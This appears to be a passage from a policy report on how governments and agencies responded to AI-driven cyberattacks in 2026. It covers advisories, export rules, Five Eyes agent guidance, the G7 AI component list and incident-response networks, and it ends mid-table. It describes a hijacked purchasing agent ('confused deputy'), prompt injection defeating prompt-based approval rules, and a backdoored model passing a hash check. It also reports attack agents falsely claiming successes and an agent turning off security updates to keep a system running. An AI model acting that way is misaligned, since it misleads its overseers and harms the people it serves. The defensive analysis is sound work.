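CERT-In called the attackers Crafty Falcon but did not say who they were or whether a state was involved. It also asked financial institutions to report incidents within six hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers*.

CISA may have built on the Indian work, since its list includes all four tools that CERT-In had named. But Censys had already found ARTEX on the same servers as CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike, so CISA could easily have reached a similar list on its own. No public document shows that either agency copied the other.

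Singapore's CSA and the FBI issued their advisories on the same day, so neither is likely to have copied the other. Since September, Singapore had averaged three times as many reported incidents a month as before. CSA attributed them to opportunistic attacks of a kind increasing worldwide and saw no coordinated campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Beef up cyberdefences now, CSA urges all organisations as reported incidents triple*. Singapore had no confirmed victims of ARTEX when the same newspaper explained the FBI's warning in *AI tool Artex hijacked for hacking globally, drawing FBI warning*.

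South Korea, where the best-documented attacks took place, relied on its police. iAfrica reported that they arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. The bank attacks are a separate case. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates* says CrowdStrike pointed to a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, who reportedly denied involvement and claimed that someone had stolen his identity. The tool's Chinese origin is not evidence against him, because ARTEX is available worldwide, as Park Sang-won, who heads South Korea's Financial Security Institute, noted.

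### Who asked the developers to stop

No agency has publicly said that it asked a developer or GitHub to withdraw one of these tools. The developers acted after private companies and researchers published their findings. On 8 October, a day after CrowdStrike's report, ARTEX's developer, the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua, announced that he would stop public releases and make the program closed source. ThreatBook, a company based in Singapore and Hong Kong, withdrew the open-source edition of CyberStrikeAI on 26 November, a day after the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet, published a count of such tools. An agency may have privately asked for either withdrawal, but the timing gives no reason to assume that one did.

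China has the most obvious authority over Li, and its 2021 rules on software flaws ban distributing tools that exploit them. It is unclear whether the ban covers a program meant for authorised tests. When reporters asked about the Korean attacks, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking, according to The Standard's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*.

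### Why export rules do not apply

Governments normally require an export licence for dangerous products they want to keep from foreigners. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations set these requirements, but section 734.7 exempts "published" software. Unclassified software generally counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it, for instance on an open website. The exemption therefore depends on how the developer distributes the program, regardless of its usefulness to criminals.

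The exemption does not cover some published encryption software or, under a 2020 rule, files posted online that a 3D printer can turn directly into a firearm. The US government could try to add attack frameworks to these exceptions, but it would need a definition that leaves out the scanners and testing tools that security teams use every day. It would also face a constitutional challenge, because American courts have treated source code as protected speech.

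The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, has a similar gap. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods and software, and each enforces them through its own laws. In 2013 they added software specially designed to command or deliver "intrusion software", which could cover parts of some attack frameworks. But the General Software Note, which applies across the lists, excludes software "in the public domain", meaning software available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright alone does not count as such a restriction, so software under an ordinary open-source licence qualifies for the exemption.

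Under these rules, a developer does not need a licence to publish an attack framework for free but may need one to sell it to a single customer abroad. ThreatBook still offers a closed edition of CyberStrikeAI to companies it has verified. It gave up the public-domain exemption for future versions when it withdrew the free edition. Neither China nor Singapore is a member of Wassenaar, though Singapore's control list is largely similar to Wassenaar's.

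Criminal law goes a little further. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, calls on its parties to criminalise supplying a program designed mainly for computer crime, if the supplier intends people to use it that way. It explicitly exempts authorised testing. Lianhe Zaobao's *被用来网攻韩国银行后 中国开发者将ARTEX转为闭源* quotes Li as writing that ARTEX was for testing systems with permission and condemning any other use, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove such intent against him. China is also not a party to the convention.

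### GitHub's rules

The hosting site GitHub allows dual-use security tools, which both defenders and attackers can use, under its acceptable use policies. It made this explicit in June 2021, after it angered researchers by removing a demonstration of an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a mail server made by GitHub's parent company. GitHub forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks. In rare cases of widespread abuse, it may also restrict a dual-use tool, usually by putting it behind a login, to disrupt an attack that uses GitHub to deliver harmful code.

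ARTEX does not fit that exception well, because the attackers downloaded it and ran it from their own servers. GitHub could still change its policy, and it has the technical means to remove a program and its forks. In November it processed one copyright complaint from the game publisher Take-Two against 3,007 linked repositories, all connected to an unofficial attempt to run *Grand Theft Auto VI* on PCs, according to GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026).

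The difference is mostly legal. American copyright law shields a host from liability for infringing copies its users post if it removes them promptly after a valid notice, so GitHub has a strong reason to comply. Removing attack tools gives it no comparable protection. The author of an open-source tool also cannot normally use copyright to recall it, because the licence allows copying.

### Publication or restriction

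Supporters of open publication argue that defenders should be able to attack their own systems with the tools criminals will use. ThreatBook made this case even as it withdrew CyberStrikeAI, calling technology "neutral" in Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework*. Public code also helps people who write detection rules, and a researcher using the name MalwareMustDie has released free rules for ARTEX. It is hard to find out how many defenders run these programs, because an internet scan can find a server with ARTEX on it but can't show whether the owner of the targeted network agreed to the test.

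The stronger argument against removal is that it comes too late. ARTEX was public for 74 days, and after Li took it down it kept spreading through forks, archived copies and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that Censys found 1,465 servers with an exposed ARTEX console in early November, though about 650 of them looked like identical installations at two hosting sites. On 23 November, Shadowserver counted more than 4,200 servers with attack frameworks, of which 87%, or roughly 3,650, were running ARTEX. The real growth was probably less steep, because Shadowserver's total had risen by more than 500 in one day, which looks more like better detection than a rush of new users. Still, neither count gives any sign that the withdrawal reduced use.

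Those who favour restriction worry most about attackers who could not have carried out their attacks without the tool. The Korean bank case supports this concern. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike judged the attacker's abilities unsophisticated but effective, and the attacker reached several of the country's largest banks. Researchers at the security company Check Point found agents in ARTEX control panels running large campaigns for a few hundred dollars with little human help.

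The same agents often failed and reported successes that had not happened. Amazon recorded apparent ARTEX activity on decoy systems but could not verify the agents' reported results elsewhere. But at these prices, an attacker can afford many failures. CrowdStrike says that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The group presumably already had skilled people, so the evidence does not show that beginners gain the most. Experts may gain just as much from attacking 200 targets at once.

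ARTEX also depends on other companies' models, so a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI can block an attacker's account. However, the FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap and had no observable safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. Stolen keys also make blocking accounts less effective. The agents on Amazon's decoys were searching for other people's keys to commercial models and using stolen ones to pay for further searches.

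Restrictions seem most likely to work before a tool's first release. ThreatBook sells only to verified companies and reserves the right to cut off those that misuse the tool. This approach would probably have delayed the attacker in South Korea more than any takedown did, but it would also shut out students and small firms that want to test their own networks. Closed editions also may not prevent a tool from spreading, since the FBI counted ARTEX PRO among the ways the tool was still spreading.

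## Joint guidance from the Five Eyes and the G7

The FBI, CISA, India's CERT-In and Singapore's CSA wrote separate warnings about AI attack tools in the autumn of 2026. Security agencies also publish joint guidance, a single document under the names of agencies from several countries. Like an ordinary advisory, joint guidance is not binding.

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published joint guidance on using AI agents. On 12 May, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) published joint guidance on what a list of an AI system's components should contain.

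### How agencies write a document together

Usually one agency leads the drafting, partners comment, and those that accept the result add their names. The template for AI guidance is the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* of 27 November 2023. Britain's NCSC led the drafting with CISA, companies and 21 other agencies and ministries, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The guidelines were endorsed by 23 agencies, according to NCSC-NZ's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023). These agencies came from 18 countries, including Chile, Israel, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems, and the NCSC aimed them mainly at companies that provide such systems.

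Agencies call the last step of issuing joint guidance "co-sealing". An agency that co-seals a document may have written a chapter or only read the final draft. The *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) states that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence agency, "contributed to or led" many joint products in 2024–25, but it does not distinguish those ASD led from those it contributed to. Six agencies may therefore co-seal a document without each independently checking every recommendation.

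CISA now routinely publishes jointly with partners. Greene, a senior CISA official, writes in the post *United in Cyber Defense* that over 90% of the agency's cybersecurity advisories in 2024 carried partners' seals. Some of those partners were other American agencies, such as the FBI. New foreign partners that year included the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine.

*Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?* (Canbaz, Otal and colleagues, 2025) examines which agencies sign joint advisories together. The researchers studied nine of the 14 joint advisories that CISA issued between November 2024 and August 2025, and counted two agencies as tied if both had signed the same one. CISA and the FBI signed all nine, so each had ties to all 40 other agencies. The researchers warn that cooperation could suffer badly if one of these central agencies lost capacity or interest.

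The researchers acknowledge that the sample partly explains the result, because every advisory came from CISA's own archive. They were surprised that German domestic intelligence and Dutch military intelligence ranked above New Zealand's cybersecurity centre. But the German and Dutch agencies had scores identical to those of Canada's intelligence service, so the three probably signed the same few advisories with very long lists of signatories.

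The 2026 guidance on agents suggests that CISA does not always have to lead. ASD is the first listed author and the copyright is Australian, so Australia probably coordinated the work, although the agencies did not name a leader.

### How the guidance reaches readers

Each agency publishes the finished document on its own website and notifies its own subscribers. New Zealand's centre posted the agent guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), on 1 May with a local email address for questions. The NSA dates the document to 30 April, probably because it was already 1 May in Wellington and Canberra when the agencies released it. CISA (2026) emailed its subscribers at 9:00 on 1 May, Washington time, and included a link to an anonymous survey.

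Other organisations then pass the guidance on to their members or clients. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, told them about the G7 list and linked to the copy on the German agency's website (WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*). Utilities could learn of the list, which Germany and Italy led, from a body they already trusted.

Readers in all five countries get the same text of the agent guidance, so they don't have to rely on news summaries that may leave out important lines. China's advice to update OpenClaw was missing from the news summary that reached Thailand. The guidance's Creative Commons licence lets anyone translate and republish it with credit, so ThaiCERT could put a complete Thai version online without asking permission. But the document has 30 pages and over 100 recommendations, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance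 on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), so a busy team would probably summarise it rather than translate it in full.

### Five groups of risk

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six agencies sort the dangers of AI agents into five groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings, not only those of the person who asked |
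| Design and configuration | The owner sets the system up insecurely | The system checks an agent's permissions when it starts and never again |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or an attacker tricks it | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a fact, and others act on it |
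| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and their scattered logs do not show which one made the mistake |

The agencies illustrate each group with an invented case. The one for privilege concerns an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers:

1. To save time, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only when it first installs the agent.
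2. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and stop checking it.
3. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gains the use of the agent's permissions.
4. The attacker sends carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments that an ordinary user could not.
5. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so nobody notices for some time.

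Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", because an attacker with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to act for them. The agencies recommend several measures that would interrupt the attack. The organisation could limit the agent to the records it needs, check its permissions at every request, and give it credentials that expire when a job is done. It could also require a person to approve every payment and contract change, which would probably stop the attack even if the other measures failed, unless the person approved requests without reading them.

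OpenClaw is exposed to much the same attack, with a malicious skill in place of the compromised tool.

### Low-risk tasks only

The most restrictive advice, in the introduction, is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give an agent broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest considering simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value.

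An agent that reads its owner's email already exceeds this limit, since most mailboxes contain sensitive data. Following the advice would mean giving up much of what makes OpenClaw attractive.

The rest of the document is somewhat inconsistent with this advice. The agencies note that AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they explain how to control "high stakes" actions by having several agents and a person approve them. An organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would need few of these controls. The agencies probably expected many readers to go further than advised and wanted to help them too.

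### Other people's components and shared intelligence

Agents often rely on tools written by strangers. The agencies warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or very similar name. An agent may also choose a tool based on its description, and tools with persuasive descriptions get chosen more often. The agencies therefore recommend plain descriptions in a standard format. This would be hard to enforce on a site like ClawHub, where people write the descriptions for the skills they publish.

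The agencies also advise organisations to allow only approved tools in approved versions and to check them regularly. This would help against an attacker who releases a harmful update to a popular skill, because the new version would not run until someone had approved it. However, urgent security fixes would also have to wait for approval.

The agencies admit that threat intelligence on attacks against AI agents is incomplete. They write that existing catalogues of attacks focus mainly on language models, while industry reports focus mainly on the misuse of AI platforms. Their reading list includes a newer catalogue specifically for agents, from the security organisation OWASP, so the gap had already begun to close.

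They recommend that organisations work with large AI developers and governments to collect information on threats, and agree on common categories so that reports from different industries are comparable. For more detail, they point readers to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. According to Greene, more than 150 experts took part in the two exercises that shaped the playbook.

The agencies did not announce a shared channel for incident reports. The guidance ends with an Australian phone number for reporting incidents, but it does not explain how, for example, New Zealand's centre would pass details of an attack on a local company's AI agent to the other five agencies.

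### What a home user can take from it

The six agencies wrote for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and never mention OpenClaw. They divide their advice between developers, vendors and operators of agents. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is an operator without a security department, and can do little with a recommendation to define legal accountability or to hire people to attack the system as a test. A few recommendations do work at home:

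- Give the agent only the files and accounts it needs.
- Require approval before it deletes anything important.
- Install few add-ons, and check where each one comes from.
- Start with simple tasks, and allow more only after the agent has handled those well.

The user would have to find these among the hundred or so others, and would still miss some basic steps because the guidance has no instructions for OpenClaw's Gateway or its chat connections. Singapore's OpenClaw advisory, which has six short points for individuals, is far more useful to this user.

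The two documents also differ on how much risk to accept. Under the Five Eyes advice, a shop owner should not use an agent to pay suppliers at all. CSA tells organisations to require human approval for financial transactions, so it seems to accept that some will use agents for them. It quotes the view of Singapore's IMDA that accepting more risk "should be an intentional decision". CSA's approach seems more realistic, given how many people had already connected OpenClaw to their accounts by then.

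The six agencies' advice on how to obtain approval is compatible with Singapore's, but Singapore's is more specific. The six agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. CSA adds that organisations should enforce this requirement through the system's own controls and not rely on an instruction in the prompt. An attacker who can plant text in the prompt might persuade the agent to ignore such an instruction, but could not so easily bypass a program that blocks a payment until a person clicks to approve it.

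On 22 June, the leaders of the same six agencies warned in a further statement that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks (NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026)). They told business leaders that delay would bring "growing and avoidable risk", as quoted by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). This statement was also not intended for home users.

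### The G7 list of AI components

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components but leaves out much of what matters about an AI model, such as how its developer trained it, so the G7 agencies wanted a version for AI.

The G7 members first published a concept, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025), on 12 June 2025. Germany's BSI and Italy's ACN then led the detailed work from August 2025 to February 2026. Experts from all the members agreed on the contents by consensus in online and hybrid meetings (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The members published the finished document in May 2026, in collaboration with the European Commission. France's ANSSI posted it on its site a day later and congratulated its German and Italian colleagues on "negotiating" it (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial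 intelligence*, ANSSI, 2026).

The list has 50 elements in seven groups. The table shows how a firm selling a small computer with OpenClaw and an open-weight model installed might begin to fill in the list. The sample entries are invented.

| Group | Elements | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The firm compiled this list on 1 June 2026, after building the software |
| System | 9 | OpenClaw, its version number, the WhatsApp connector and three skills; messages go from WhatsApp to the Gateway and on to the model |
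| Models | 13 | The model's name, version, developer and licence, and a hash of its weights |
| Datasets | 10 | Unknown, because the developer has not published the training data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Node.js, container software and a link to the list of hardware parts |
| Security | 4 | Pairing codes for unknown senders, tools in a container, a link to known flaws |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Share of prompt injections that succeeded in a named test; time in operation |

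The hash in the third row is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. A customer who downloads the weights again can calculate the hash and compare it with the list. A match shows that the customer has the file the firm described, but not that the file is safe. If the developer had trained the model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase, the hash would still match.

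The infrastructure entry would have helped in the autumn of 2026, when attackers were exploiting a flaw in Node.js. The firm could have searched its lists for the affected versions and told the customers using them to update. The metadata can also record that one program largely derives from another. This is useful for open-source agents, because the seller of an OpenClaw fork could see that a flaw in OpenClaw might affect the fork too.

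### Elements that are hard to measure

Allan Friedman led CISA's work on software bills of materials from August 2021 to July 2025. He liked much of the G7 document but found many of its groups "hard to measure or even hard to define" in a way that works across organisations, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

The "security metric" in the last row of the sample depends on what the test counts, unlike a version number or a hash. The prompt injection contest that OpenClaw's developers cite, for example, excluded harm that the user could see. A test that counted every harmful action could produce a higher figure for the same model. Two sellers could both report the metric honestly, and a buyer still could not compare their figures.

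Friedman also objected to the title. The agencies called the elements a minimum but made none mandatory. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI 'ingredients list'*, he describes them as types of data that could be useful. A true minimum would probably be shorter. If a small developer can supply ten of the 50 elements, a buyer can't tell from the document whether these are the ten that matter most.

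Two people who build tools for making such lists also spoke to CyberScoop. Dmitry Raidman of Cybeats thought the document covered 80% to 90% of what was needed but did not adequately address what happens while the system runs. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber worried that organisations might find it hard to apply. Both have a commercial interest in the lists becoming common, so their reservations are more persuasive than their praise.

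Raidman's objection is particularly important for agents. If the owner of the small computer installs a fourth skill on the first evening, the firm's list is out of date.

The G7 experts considered adding an element for how much an AI system can decide on its own, since this affects how much damage a compromise could do. They decided against a separate element and noted that countries may deal with autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules. Two copies of OpenClaw could therefore have almost identical lists even if one needed its owner's approval for every command and the other never did. A careful seller could mention the difference under security controls, but other sellers might leave it out.

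### What several names add, and who is missing

A document signed by agencies from several countries is harder to dismiss as serving one country's interests than, for example, the American government's tests of DeepSeek. A company that sells in Toronto, London and Sydney can also write one set of internal rules when the agencies in all three countries give the same advice.

The signatories are mostly allies, however. The NCSC described its 2023 guidelines as the first of their kind "to be agreed globally", but Nigeria was the only African country to sign and Chile the only one in Latin America. China, India and Thailand did not sign. The agent guidance comes from just five countries, which do not include China or Singapore, although Singapore has extensive practical experience with OpenClaw.

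China's absence matters more for the G7 list, because Chinese companies make many of the most widely used open-weight models. Only the developer can fill in most of the entries on training data, and no G7 agency can order a Chinese company to do so. A large European customer could still refuse to buy without the information, but this works less well when the weights are free to download, because the developer has no sale to lose.

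The countries involved also change from one document to the next. The 15 July 2026 guidance on handling reports of flaws came only from American, British, Dutch and Japanese bodies, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*. A new list of minimum elements for ordinary software had authors from 14 countries, including India's CERT-In (NCSC-NZ's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026)). The Australian Signals Directorate also lists agencies from South Korea, Poland and Slovakia, but none from the United Kingdom. India's participation shows that a country outside the usual alliances can join when the subject is technical enough.

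### How long agreement takes

The G7 list took eleven months from first concept to publication. OpenClaw did not exist when the experts started on the details, and ThaiCERT had already warned about it by the time they finished. The agent guidance appeared about seven weeks after China's alert, but how long it took to draft is not public.

Agencies can agree much faster in an emergency, as the same five countries did over Log4Shell. Their joint advisory covered one flaw and the known ways to fix it. Guidance on a whole class of software requires many more judgements that agencies can disagree about, such as which tasks count as low-risk.

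Slow agreement does less harm when the advice is general, such as "Give an agent only the access it needs", which will probably still be right in 2030. Advice about which version is safe can be out of date within a week, so joint guidance of this kind can't replace quick national warnings. A user who had waited for the joint guidance would have run OpenClaw for months without official advice.

### Whether anyone follows the advice

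No public figures show how many organisations changed anything because of either document. CISA's survey collects opinions from people who choose to answer. The agency counts its products more readily than it measures their effect, and according to Greene it released over 1,300 of them in 2024.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CISA had no measures of how well its support for the communications sector worked and had not evaluated the feedback it received (Defense Daily's *CISA Lacks Metrics To Assess Support For Communications Sector, GAO Says*). In another report, the GAO found mixed feedback on CISA's services for industrial control systems among officials from CISA and 13 organisations outside the federal government, and stressed the importance of measuring customer service (Industrial Cyber's *GAO uncovers mixed feedback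 on CISA’s OT cybersecurity services*). Neither audit covered CISA's guidance on AI, so they show that CISA has had trouble measuring its effect, but not that readers ignore that guidance.

There are early signs of interest in the G7 list. By 15 May, three days after its publication, a developer had released an open-source tool for producing lists in its format (PyPI's *tibet-ai-sbom* (2026)). When CISA and its partners revised their advice on ordinary software, they referred readers to the G7 document instead of adding their own AI elements, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026). In June, *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank that Friedman advises, looked at ways to increase the supply of such lists and the demand for them. None of this shows that sellers of AI systems are giving their customers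 complete lists.

Buyers may do more than the agencies to get suppliers to list the components of their AI systems. *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme*, an article in the German magazine IT-Administrator, advises readers to insist on such a list when they buy an AI system, although the G7 document is not binding in any member country. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, says the list could also help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

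The agent guidance could gain force in a similar way. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects demands on companies to rise and advises companies to keep records of how they reduce the risks (Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026)). After a break-in, an insurer or a court might ask why a company gave an agent access to its payment system when six agencies had advised against it. People who run OpenClaw at home will seldom face that question. The guidance would help them most if it persuaded developers to ship agents with safer default settings. Researchers could check for this by comparing versions released before and after May 2026.

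## Response-team networks, the United Nations contact list and US-China talks

Joint guidance takes months to write, and its signatories are mostly allies. A response team that finds a dangerous flaw has to reach a particular person in another country, possibly a rival one, before attackers find it. The team can use the professional networks that response teams have built or the United Nations list of official contacts, which launched in 2024. In September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

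### FIRST

FIRST, the association that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, had more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries at the start of 2026 (Lagonsin, *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence*, 2026). They range from national response teams to the security departments of Google, Airbus and Samsung. CISA, Japan's JPCERT/CC and Thailand's ThaiCERT are members, and China's national team, CNCERT/CC, says in its own profile that it is a full member. The Chinese and Thai teams therefore already shared a network when ThaiCERT learned of the OpenClaw alert from a news site.

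The most useful thing FIRST offers is probably the database, described in its 2018 slides, of incident responders at member teams and their encryption keys. CNCERT could encrypt a message with CISA's key so that only CISA can read it, and sign it with CNCERT's own key so that CISA can check that nobody forged it. Members also get mailing lists, chat channels and a platform for sharing incident descriptions that software can process. *The FIRST*, by France's government response team CERT-FR, a member since 2000, lists alerts about possible flaws among the network's uses.

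To become a full member of FIRST, a team needs two existing members as sponsors, a site visit, and a self-assessment against a standard maturity model. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute was the main sponsor of Serbia's national team and sent representatives to visit it. The team became a full member seven months after first attending FIRST's annual conference, according to RATEL's *National CERT becomes member of FIRST* (2020). Visitors can judge whether a team is competent and handles secrets carefully, but they can't judge what its government will later do with a secret, which is the main worry between rivals.

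### APCERT and the European network

The Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT) is a smaller, regional network. Its members share threat intelligence, coordinate their response to incidents, and hold drills. CNCERT helped found it, and JPCERT/CC and ThaiCERT are members, but the United States has no national team in the network. A steering committee decides who joins. The committee admitted Pakistan's national team in February 2026, according to ProPakistani's *Pakistan Joins Asia Pacific Cyber Response Network* (2026).

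Chinese and Taiwanese specialists still meet through APCERT, although Beijing broke off official contact with Taipei in 2016. The programme for the November 2025 annual meeting in Australia (APCERT, 2025) lists a talk by Denise Tsai of Taiwan's response team on attacks delivered through cloud services, followed by Ming Liu of China's CNCERT with a survey of large language models for code security. A South Korean researcher was due to speak the same morning on running AI services securely.

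The drills use invented attacks. The July 2025 scenario combined ransomware with generative AI (TWCERT/CC, 2025). In August 2026, the teams practised responding to attackers who had taken over the software that IT departments use to manage computers remotely (TWCERT/CC, 2026). That is also good practice for dealing with a hijacked AI agent such as OpenClaw, which lets whoever controls it run commands on someone else's machine.

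Southeast Asian countries have their own drill. Its twentieth round, in Singapore in October 2025, was the first held in person, which let members of the different teams meet. The 36 participants came from ten ASEAN states, five partner countries and Timor-Leste, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTS From ASEAN Member States Gather In Singapore For The First Time* (2025).

The EU's network of response teams currently operates under the NIS2 Directive of 2022. It includes the teams designated by member states and the team that protects the EU's own institutions, and ENISA serves as its secretariat. The teams exchange information about incidents, near misses and flaws, and can coordinate a response when a member asks. CNCERT is not a member, but it could write to Germany's team directly, and the German team could alert the rest of the EU if the message's sharing label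 allowed it.

### Sanctions, withdrawals and staff cuts

FIRST is a non-profit based in North Carolina, so it must follow American law. In May 2019, the US government placed export restrictions on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and in September FIRST suspended the company's membership. FIRST's executive director, Chris Gibson, told FierceTelecom that FIRST should be a forum where companies such as Huawei can take part. FIRST also warned that rules that directly affect cooperation can endanger the internet's stability and security (TechNode, 2019).

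The suspension shut Huawei's security staff out of a network for discussing incidents, while telephone companies around the world kept using Huawei's equipment. Those companies could still write to Huawei directly. FIRST promised to work on a solution with Huawei and the export control office of the US Commerce Department. In June 2020 the department let American companies share some technology with Huawei in technical standards bodies, but this exception was not for incident response.

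CNCERT kept its FIRST membership because the American restrictions named Huawei, not the Chinese response team. In its profile, CNCERT claims partnerships with 274 teams in 81 countries and regions as of 2021. If the United States put CNCERT on the same list as Huawei, FIRST would presumably have to suspend it too, and CISA would lose its simplest way of reaching Chinese colleagues.

In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 organisations. These included the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which connects countries that want help with their cyber defences to those that can provide it, and a European centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats, such as sabotage combined with disinformation. Response teams don't use either body to send each other urgent warnings, so the withdrawal probably did not interrupt any. It is most likely to affect countries that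 still need help setting up a national response team, including more than half of the countries in Oceania.

Cuts at CISA could do more harm to everyday contact. The agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025. It still publishes alerts and signs joint guidance, and the effect is hard to see from outside because public documents would not show an unanswered email from a foreign team. Experienced people are also leaving, including the vulnerability response chief, whose departure CISA announced in October. Trump also replaced the White House's cyber director after growing technology outages, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Colleagues abroad may need years to trust the successors as much.

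### The United Nations directory

Response teams have their own networks, but a foreign ministry that suspects another state of an attack may not know whom to call. UN expert groups proposed national points of contact and a directory of them in reports from 2013 and 2015, according to *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In 2022, a UN working group open to all member states agreed to set up the directory.

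The United Nations contact list opened in May 2024. By then 92 countries had named contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security*, and the total later passed 120, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*. Countries can name both technical and diplomatic contacts, as the think tank interface explains. The list is meant to let governments communicate securely and directly about incidents, so that a misunderstanding doesn't grow into a conflict.

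In a hypothetical case, a hospital in Chile loses access to its patient records in an attack from rented servers in Portugal. Chile's technical contact could find the Portuguese one in the directory and send the time of the attack, the servers' addresses and a request to preserve their logs. If Chile suspected a government was behind the attack, its diplomatic contact could ask that government's foreign ministry for an explanation. Taking part is voluntary, and being on the list does not oblige anyone to help.

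Before the launch, UNIDIR (2023) studied older contact lists in disarmament and cybersecurity and surveyed UN members on what they wanted. Such lists can go out of date when officials change jobs. The UN's disarmament office planned a simulation for early 2025 with UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union. Contacts were to practise using the directory and learn who does what, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*. An exercise like this is a good test of whether people can find one another, but not of whether a government under suspicion would reply honestly.

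The working group finished in July 2025, after eleven main sessions under the Singaporean ambassador Burhan Gafoor. A permanent body called the Global Mechanism has taken over its work, including further development of the directory, as Digital Watch expected in *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). At its first meeting, in March 2026, members elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. Russia objected to how the choice had been prepared, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Given this dispute, members will probably not agree quickly on stricter duties to answer requests.

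A delegate at the mechanism's 2026 plenary suggested the directory as a topic for one of its thematic groups (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, transcript). The groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December, according to ThreatCluster (2026), an automated summary of a UN page.

According to the UN transcript, Vanuatu's delegate worried about coherence between the directory, the 24-hour network under the UN's cybercrime convention, and the long-standing ties between response teams. In a small country, the same few officials may have to answer all of these. In a larger country, different offices may handle them, and a message about a software flaw could reach a police officer who has no reason to treat it as urgent.

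### The United States and China, 2015 to 2026

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks for commercial gain. They also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious activity, and agreed to set up regular meetings of senior officials and a hotline for requests that stalled. The officials had met three times by the end of 2016. The first Trump administration replaced these meetings with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which was held in October 2017 and then lapsed. In 2018, American officials accused China of breaking the promise on theft.

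The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but published no agreement. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

| Date in 2026 | Agreed or announced | Left open |
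|---|---|---|
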